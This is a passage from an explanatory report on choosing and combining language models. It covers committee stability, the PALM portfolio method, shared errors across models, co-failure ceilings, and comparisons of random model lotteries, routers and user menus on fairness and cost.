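| 3 | k/8 | 6.25% | 2/k |
| All rounds | k | | 16/k |

The final committee is within a factor of 16 of local stability, or about 19 after allowing for a small sampling error. This proves that a constant factor is possible, but it guarantees nothing for a committee of 16 or fewer models. With k models, the limit on the share of users who prefer any given outside model is 16/k, so a company would need 32 models to ensure that at most half do. For a ranking that has to be stable at every length, the factor rises to 64.

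The method needs more comparisons from each user as the committee grows. It also chooses each new pair based on the user's earlier answers, so a leaderboard's operator can't apply it to votes already collected.

#### The Arena simulation

The guarantee is so weak for short lists that the case for the method depends on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models in an Arena dataset and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. They then created artificial users, each with a ranking close to that of one category. The number of users for each category was proportional to its number of votes.

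When users stayed very close to their category's ranking, both the top four and the top five of the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability. More than a fifth of users preferred some lower-ranked model to all of the top five. With moderate variation among users, only the top five failed, and with a lot of variation, no list failed. Two rankings based on the rounding method were stable at every length in all three settings. The ranking that adds one model per round did slightly better, although it lacks the theoretical guarantee.

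The simulated users are more uniform than real ones, because each has one fixed ranking that reflects one kind of prompt. Someone who asks for both code and poems would belong to more than one category. The simulation shows that categories differ enough to make a Bradley-Terry top five unrepresentative, but only if users specialise.

A simpler approach is to include each group's favourite model. In a separate test on artificial populations, this worked well when each group's members had similar tastes, but it violated local stability when their tastes varied widely, because many users then preferred other models to their group's favourite.

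### Training a small portfolio

A developer who trains its own models can create the members of a committee instead of choosing from existing models. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called PALM. It assumes the developer has several reward functions, which are programs that score answers on qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. A user's preferences are a set of weights on these qualities. PALM looks for a small portfolio of models in which, for every possible set of weights, at least one model scores nearly as well as a model trained for those weights.

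PALM starts from a grid of possible weights but avoids training a model for each one. Suppose the model trained only for helpfulness scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on brevity, and the model trained only for brevity scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights on both qualities, each model scores 0.7. No model can score more than 0.85, the average of the best scores, 0.9 and 0.8. Because 0.7 is more than 80% of 0.85, a developer who accepts a loss of 20% can skip training a model for equal weights, but one who accepts only 10% needs to train another model. Once every set of weights in the grid is within the accepted loss, PALM removes models that the others make unnecessary.

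| Experiment | Qualities | Weightings in the grid | Weightings that needed their own model | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

(In the safety and assistant experiments, Kim and colleagues adjusted how a model generates its answers instead of training new models.)

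The portfolios are far smaller than the proven upper limit. That limit is 557 models for two qualities, a grid that reaches down to weights of 1%, and a tolerance of about 20% plus a fixed allowance.

PALM's portfolios generally left smaller worst-case gaps than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights, except for a few small portfolios. The comparison favours PALM because it tried at least twice as many weightings as it kept, while the other methods kept all of theirs. However, replacing PALM's grid with an evenly spaced one generally made the results worse with a similar amount of training, so the extra attempts don't explain the whole difference.

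Evenly spaced weights can also produce redundant models. In the safety experiment, when asked about killing rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on both qualities gave almost the same answer as the model trained only for safety. With PALM's weights of about 70% and 30%, the model's answer differed from those of both models trained for a single quality.

PALM's guarantee applies only to reward functions. If the helpfulness score doesn't match what users find helpful, a portfolio can cover every set of weights and still serve some users badly. The experiments used small, older models with at most 7 billion parameters, so we don't know how many models a large developer would need.

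### How much models' failures overlap

Whether a committee is worthwhile depends on how often its members fail on the same tasks. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the share of tasks that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example with 100 tasks, the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.82, while those of A and C have a correlation of −0.15, which makes C an unusually good complement to A. If both correlations were 0.3, adding B to A would give a coverage of 91%, and adding C would give only 86%. A weaker model like C improves coverage more than a stronger one like B only if it solves more of the tasks that A fails.

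A common rule of thumb is to combine models from different families, meaning different developers' model lines. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers called probes to read from each model's internal activations whether it judged a claim to be true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another type of probe, it was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

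The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint failures by 1.6 percentage points. Lowering one model's error rate to 15% would cut them by the same amount. Gorbett and colleagues also found that joint failures ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a company learns much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

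Shared errors reduce accuracy more when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. The best model got 90.5% of them right and a majority vote got 84.3% right, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right.

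The 98.4% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because coverage on multiple-choice tests includes lucky guesses. If every question had four options, 15 models guessing independently at random would cover about 98.7% of the questions.

### The ceiling for any committee

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often all the models in a pool are wrong on the same request. This co-failure rate, β, is one minus the coverage of the whole pool. Any system that returns one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by picking a model for each request, has an accuracy of at most 1 − β. The most it can gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β. For a pool of just A and C, the maximum gain is 20% − 5%, the same 15 points as before.

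Correlations between pairs of models don't determine β, so a company has to count the tasks that every model fails. Suppose three models face four equally common kinds of task. If all three solve one kind, and only one model, different each time, solves each of the others, then β is zero. If all three fail one kind, and only one model, different each time, fails each of the others, then β is 25%. In both cases, each model fails half of all tasks and each pair fails together on a quarter, so the error rates and correlations are the same.

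In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models from 21 providers had all failed the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, which put the ceiling on their combined accuracy at 94.8%. But a September audit, described on the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), traced all 17 to mistakes in the evaluation, reducing the count to zero. Sixteen were due to grading errors, such as a reference answer in a form that no response could match, and the other was due to an answer that had been cut off.

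The first version had also found that all the models failed 10 of 79 science questions asked without their multiple-choice options, but most of those 10 made no sense without the options. Each of the 54 questions that did make sense was answered correctly by at least one model. The audit left no mathematics, science or programming question that all the models failed. It left one among 124 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and reviewers thought that question was ambiguous.

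Wrong reference answers can mislead anyone who selects a set of models by their failures. A question with a wrong reference answer stays on the list of failures until the company adds a model that happens to give the same wrong answer, and that model then appears to cover the others' failure. *CO · FAILURE* recommends reading the questions that every model gets wrong before drawing conclusions from them.

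A co-failure rate near zero for 67 models also doesn't mean that a small committee would cover every question. If each model had an independent 10% chance of solving a question, at least one of the 67 would almost certainly solve it, but a committee of three would have only a 27% chance of including a model that solved it.

The easier tests also leave little room for improvement. The best model answered 98.8% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, so even perfect selection among all 67 models could add only 1.2 percentage points. A company will learn more about which models would complement its best one by testing them on its own tasks that the best model still fails.

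## Drawing at random, routing, or letting users choose

Running several models on every request is often too expensive. A company that pays for only one answer per request can draw the model at random from a lottery, use a router that picks a model based on the request, or let users pick from a menu.

### Two models and two groups

Suppose model A satisfies 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, while model B does the reverse.

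| Method | Group 1 satisfied | Group 2 satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 80% | 40% |
| B for everyone | 40% | 80% |
| Even draw between A and B | 60% | 60% |
| Routing by group | 80% | 80% |

The even draw raises the worse-served group from 40% to 60%, and no other split raises it further. But a draw averages the models' results, so each group does worse than it would with the model that serves it better. Routing by group gives each group that model.

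A router that recognises a group's members with probability r satisfies 40% + 40% × r of them, so it beats the even draw for that group if r is above one half. A router can be right most of the time overall and still do worse than the even draw for one group. If the groups are equal in size and the router recognises 95% of group 1 but only 40% of group 2, it is right about two thirds of the time but satisfies only 56% of group 2.

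Letting users choose can satisfy more people than routing by group because it also helps people whose tastes differ from their group's. If all users knew which model suited them, between 80% and 100% of each group would be satisfied, depending on how often the two models satisfy the same people. But if A is the default and nobody changes it, only 40% of group 2 would be satisfied.

In the English-Spanish example, giving each language group its own maximal lottery raises the guarantee from 40% to 50% if the provider recognises every user's language. If the provider mistakes a share e of each group for the other, the lowest win rate falls to 50% − 20% × e for English speakers and 50% − 30% × e for Spanish speakers. Routing therefore beats the single lottery as long as e is below one third.

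Even perfect routing by language gives Spanish speakers an equal mix of the three models, because their preferences form a cycle. Letting them choose from a menu could do much better. Suppose they split into three equal camps, each with a different favourite, and everyone picks their favourite. Against any one of the three models, the menu then ties for the third of speakers who chose that model and wins for the other two thirds. Counting a tie as half a win, the menu's win rate is 83%, compared with 50% for the equal mix.

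### When a blind draw still makes sense

A provider often doesn't know which group a user belongs to, because most people don't tell a chatbot their age or ethnic group. The language of a prompt is easier to detect, but it only roughly indicates the user's group.

In other cases the provider knows a user's group, but the law or its own policy forbids acting on it. A robust lottery can still help, because it needs group labels only to compute the probabilities. An analyst can compute them using votes from volunteers who agreed to state their ethnic group, and the company can then apply the same probabilities to all customers without asking for their ethnic group.

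A draw is also safer when there is little evidence about each group. Routing by language requires choosing models separately for each language. With as few votes as Arena has for Chinese prompts, a company could easily replace a reasonable general lottery with a poor language-specific one.

Random assignment is the simplest way to compare models in use. If a router sends all the hard questions to A, users may complain more about A even if it is the better model. A company can avoid this by assigning a small share of requests at random instead of through the router. For example, splitting 5% of 100,000 requests evenly between two models would let the company estimate the share of satisfied users for each model to within about two percentage points.

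### How well routers predict the right model

Most routers predict which models will answer a request correctly. A typical router turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to estimate each model's chance of a correct answer. It then subtracts a penalty for each model's expected cost and picks the model with the highest result.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. Its data contain 391,645 records, each showing how one model did on one prompt. Some methods were tested on 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, and others on 13 flagship models with very different prices. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average results for the small models.

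| How each question gets its model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Even draw over all 20 models | 48.8% |
| Weakest router (RouterDC) | 61.3% |
| Best single model for every question | 68.0% |
| Best router (Avengers) | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The even draw does 19 points worse than the best single model, so drawing from an unselected list can greatly reduce performance. The best router gains 3.9 points over the best single model, about a sixth of what a perfect router would gain. It nearly matches picking one model per dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn broad differences, such as between mathematics and programming.

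Routers do worst on questions that few models answer correctly. At most three of the 20 small models were right on 410 questions, or 11.9% of the test set. On these questions, two of the leading routers, Avengers and EmbedLLM, were right 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Both did better than picking a model uniformly at random, which would have been right at most 15% of the time, but they usually failed to pick a model that was right.

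With the flagship models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. Li and colleagues credited each router with its most accurate setting, which slightly favors the routers. Several other methods did not beat GPT-5. OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, has a commercial router that was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5. That figure reflects OpenRouter's list of models as well as its routing, because users could not change the list.

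Li and colleagues measured how well a perfect router could do with model lists of different sizes, and found that choosing the models carefully helped more than adding models. Most of the gain came from the first few models, and a small list of the most accurate models could beat a larger random one. They compared lists of the most accurate models only with random ones, so a list chosen for models that cover each other's failures might do better.

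They also found large differences in speed that a router would miss if it considered only accuracy and cost. On one test of tool use, one model took about 262 seconds to respond and another, with similar accuracy and cost, took about 32.

#### Many methods, almost the same result

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The five most accurate methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 points apart on average. One of the leaders was the simple nearest-neighbour method, which finds the training questions most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, depending on the benchmark.

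Part of this gap could be luck, because a perfect router gets credit for every lucky guess. Lu and colleagues tested this on one benchmark by having models answer each question ten times and counting the majority result. The perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. This check would miss a model that keeps guessing the same lucky option, but random variation between answers clearly explains little of the gap.

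On the same benchmark, most of the routers' shortfall (65%) again came from a small share of questions, the 14% that at most three of nine models could answer. Lu and colleagues found that routers learn mainly which models are strong overall, so they keep choosing those models even when a weaker one has the right answer. Thirteen times as much training data, larger encoders and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The researchers suggest letting routers see the beginning of a model's answer, since the request alone may not contain enough information.

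A preference for strong models also wastes money. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) raised the budget for several routers on RouterBench, where GPT-4 is the strongest and most expensive model. At higher budgets, some routers sent almost every question to GPT-4, although a perfect router that chose the cheapest of equally good models would use it for fewer than one in five. For 94.7% of the questions, equally good models were available at different prices.

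The routers favored the more expensive of two equally good models because of each model's average score across all questions. When Lai and colleagues removed these averages from three types of router, the routers chose the more expensive model only about 50% of the time. But removing the averages often led to worse answers, because they also contain useful information about quality. Lai and colleagues trained a router, EquiRouter, to use price only when choosing between models of nearly equal quality. It saved money in their tests, while Lu and colleagues found that it was level with the other leading routers in accuracy and cost-adjusted scores.

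Routers that can decline requests can also look better than they are by answering too few. In tests by Hu, Zhan and colleagues, this was the most common way the cheapest policies broke their limits on new requests. They answered too few requests in 17% of all cases, made too many errors in 11%, and did both in 2%.

#### Commercial routers against a random draw

In October 2026, *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues) compared six commercial routers with a random draw between two models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Opus 5. For each router, the draw's probabilities were set so that its average cost matched the router's. The test had 800 questions from eight areas, including programming, mathematics and office work.

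| Router | Settings tested | Points behind the random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Orca | 1 | 10.5 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | 4.1 and 8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | 2.2 and 8.4 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | 2.0 to 8.8 |
| Nadir | 2 | 1.4 and 1.8 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | 1.0 (within the margin of error) |

No router beat the draw, even when Wang and colleagues restricted the draw to models the router could use. The vLLM router came closest, but it was the only one they had fitted to their own training data.

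The draw does well here because its two models are good for their price. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so no mix of the two can be much less accurate than the best model. Most of the routers also used models that were worse value. Orca spread the questions from each benchmark over dozens of models and did worst, which fits the poor result of the even draw over 20 small models.

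A buyer would have to test many models to find such a pair. Wang and colleagues, who all work at the company Fastino Labs, tested 26. Like the Zero router, their draw mixes models to fit a budget, not to protect any group.

The paper also tried to improve on the random draw with its own router, which sends the questions it predicts to be hard to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. The router was about as accurate as the random draw at every budget. Even when each question's difficulty was known perfectly, a list of more than two models gained at most one point.

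#### What the usual score rewards

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy and cost, gives them little reason to send the hardest questions to the strongest model. They use a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty d with probability σ(θ − d). Here are the results for a weak model with ability 0 and a strong one with ability 2:

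| Difficulty of the question | Weak model is right | Strong model is right | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (easy) | 95.3% | 99.3% | 4 points |
| 1 (medium) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46 points |
| 5 (very hard) | 0.7% | 4.7% | 4 points |

When the budget allows the strong model for only some questions, a router improves accuracy most by using it for those of medium difficulty. In one test by Wang and colleagues, using the strong model for fairly hard questions gave 6.3 points more accuracy than using it for the hardest fifth. They think users would still want the strong model to attempt the hardest questions. They acknowledge that this is a judgement, and a company that pays for many failed attempts may disagree.

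The usual score also favours people whose questions have short answers. Every answer counts equally towards accuracy, but long answers cost more, so the cheapest way to gain accuracy is to use the strong model for questions it will answer briefly. In the same test, using it for the 20% of questions with the shortest answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than using it for the hardest 20%, and cost 1.5% as much. Five of the 14 commercial settings tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models, although those questions were usually harder. A company that routes this way could unintentionally give worse service to people with long, difficult requests.

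All this evidence concerns routers that predict correctness, mostly on questions with answers that a computer or an AI judge can check. Wang and colleagues used only English questions and single-turn conversations. Detecting that a prompt is in Polish is much easier than predicting whether a model will get a physics problem wrong. So routing by language could work well where routing by difficulty fails, if there are enough votes to know which models Polish speakers prefer.

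### What providers offer

ChatGPT has largely moved from routing to letting users choose a model from a menu. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on measured correctness, users' preferences between answers, and instances of users switching models themselves. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it was already planning to combine the models into one.

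The router drew a backlash within days of the launch (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, and gave them the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI said it aimed "to maximize choice" (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to a WIRED report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The Decoder article adds that the new default was also the cheapest model in its series.

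Users on the more expensive plans kept automatic switching for longer. Earlier in 2026, with GPT-5.5, OpenAI let them turn it on or off. In August it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much the model thinks, and began using the same model for quick answers and deeper reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that more thinking should not feel like a switch to another model with its own tone or style. On 14 September, OpenAI retired automatic switching from quick answers to reasoning for these subscribers as well.

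ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, it may also switch when a user reaches a usage limit, and business customers still have a setting that adds thinking automatically.

OpenAI removed its router for reasons of choice and consistency, so we can't infer much from the removal about how accurately the router chose. We also can't infer much about routing by language or taste, because the router mainly decided how much thinking a question needed. But the concern about tone applies to lotteries too. If a lottery mixes models from four companies and draws again for every message, users will notice the changes in style.

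Developers can still buy automatic selection. Wang and colleagues tested products from large platforms, such as OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, and from specialists, such as Not Diamond. Several let the customer prioritise either cost or quality. Nadir chose only among Anthropic's Claude models, whereas OpenRouter's list covers many companies.

None of these products is a robust lottery, and Khalaf and colleagues report no service that assigns live requests this way. Finding out how users react to a robust lottery, as opposed to how they voted on single answers, would require a trial.

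### Is it fair to leave the model to chance?

Under a lottery, two people can ask the same question and get answers of different quality, and neither can do anything about it. The same person can also get different answers on different days. A single model's answers can vary too, but a lottery adds differences between models in knowledge, style and how readily they help.

How often the company draws makes a large difference. Suppose A gives each member of group 1 a good answer 80% of the time, B does so 40% of the time, and the company picks each model with equal probability. If it draws once per user, half of the group gets 80% good answers for as long as the assignment lasts, and the other half gets 40%. If it draws for every request, everyone in the group gets about 60% in the long run, but the model may change in the middle of a conversation.

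Drawing once per conversation is a reasonable compromise. After 20 conversations of similar length, about 96% of users will have had A for between 6 and 14 of them, so between 52% and 68% of their answers will have been good. Keeping the same model throughout a conversation also avoids repeating computation. Wang and colleagues note that a provider can store some of a model's computation and reuse it for the next message, but a different model can't use it.

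Drawing a model once per user makes more sense when consistency matters over a long period, as with a tutor that a pupil uses all year. The company can avoid leaving users stuck with a model that suits them poorly by letting them switch or by drawing again after a few months.

#### Audits and debugging

A lottery is harder to test than a single model. In the four-model Arena lottery, Opus 4 answers 6.7% of requests. An auditor who can only send requests to the service needs 44 requests for a 95% chance of reaching Opus 4 at least once, and far more to find a rare fault in it. Auditors should therefore have direct access to every model, test each one separately and weight the results by the lottery's probabilities.

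To investigate a complaint, the company needs to know which model answered. It should record the model's exact version and the lottery's probabilities at the time. It can also calculate the draw from a secret key and the conversation's number. Users then can't predict which model they will get, but an auditor can repeat the draw and check that nobody interfered. Auditing a router takes much the same work, because the auditor has to find out both why the router chose a model and what the model did.

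#### Equal chances and scarce goods

The main reply to the complaint about luck is that everyone had the same chances beforehand. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend randomness on related grounds in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. When there are too few jobs or places for everyone with a claim to one, always choosing the highest scorers gives the others no chance, even though their claims also count. A lottery can give them a chance, and a weighted lottery can still favour stronger claims.

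This argument fits some model lotteries better than others. If a company can afford its best model for only a fifth of requests, access is scarce, and a draw is a fair way to share it among people with similar needs. In the example with A and B, nothing is scarce, because giving group 1 model A takes nothing away from group 2. The only reason to draw is that the company can't tell the groups apart or isn't allowed to treat them differently. Once it can route requests or let users choose, equal chances are a poor reason to give people worse answers.

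Giving every user the same chance of getting each model also doesn't give them the same chance of a good answer. If three quarters of requests go to A, the lottery satisfies 70% of group 1 but only 50% of group 2. A robust lottery is designed to reduce this kind of gap, but that doesn't justify giving some people a model that is worse for everyone. If one model is clearly more accurate on questions about drug doses, for example, all users should get it for those questions.

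Routing can also be unfair. A Polish speaker who shares the taste of most English speakers gets the wrong model when routing is based on language, and a company could use routing to give some groups a cheaper service. A company that routes by group should let users correct such mistakes by choosing a different model from a menu.

#### When everyone depends on one model

Lotteries may also help counter algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations use the same system. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that an arbitrary decision by one algorithm is usually not a special moral problem. It becomes one when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or algorithms built on the same data, because the same people may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. They suggest randomness as one way to break this pattern.

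A chatbot that relies on one model has an equivalent problem, because that model's mistakes reach every user. Suppose each of four models has an independent 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given month. If a company uses only one, it has a 5% chance of a fault that affects everyone. If it draws equally from all four, the chance of at least one fault rises to 19%, but each fault affects only a quarter of requests. The expected number of bad answers is the same, but the lottery replaces a rare large failure with more frequent small ones. This is useful if the company can detect a fault and move its traffic to the other models.

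The benefit is clearer when a person faces many decisions. Suppose ten employers use AI to screen applicants, and each available model wrongly rejects one in five qualified people. If all ten employers use the same model, a fifth of qualified applicants are rejected everywhere. Now suppose there are five such models, each rejecting a different fifth. If every employer draws one of the five independently for each applicant, each qualified applicant still faces two rejections on average, but the chance of being rejected by all ten employers is about one in ten million.

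The employers could also avoid the problem without randomness if two of them used each model, since every qualified applicant would then get exactly two rejections. But someone would have to coordinate them, and employers who all follow the same leaderboard are likely to buy the same winner. A lottery needs no coordination, but it changes nothing if all five models reject the same people. And if one supplier screens applicants for all ten employers, it has to draw again for each employer. With a single draw per applicant, a fifth of qualified people would again get ten rejections.
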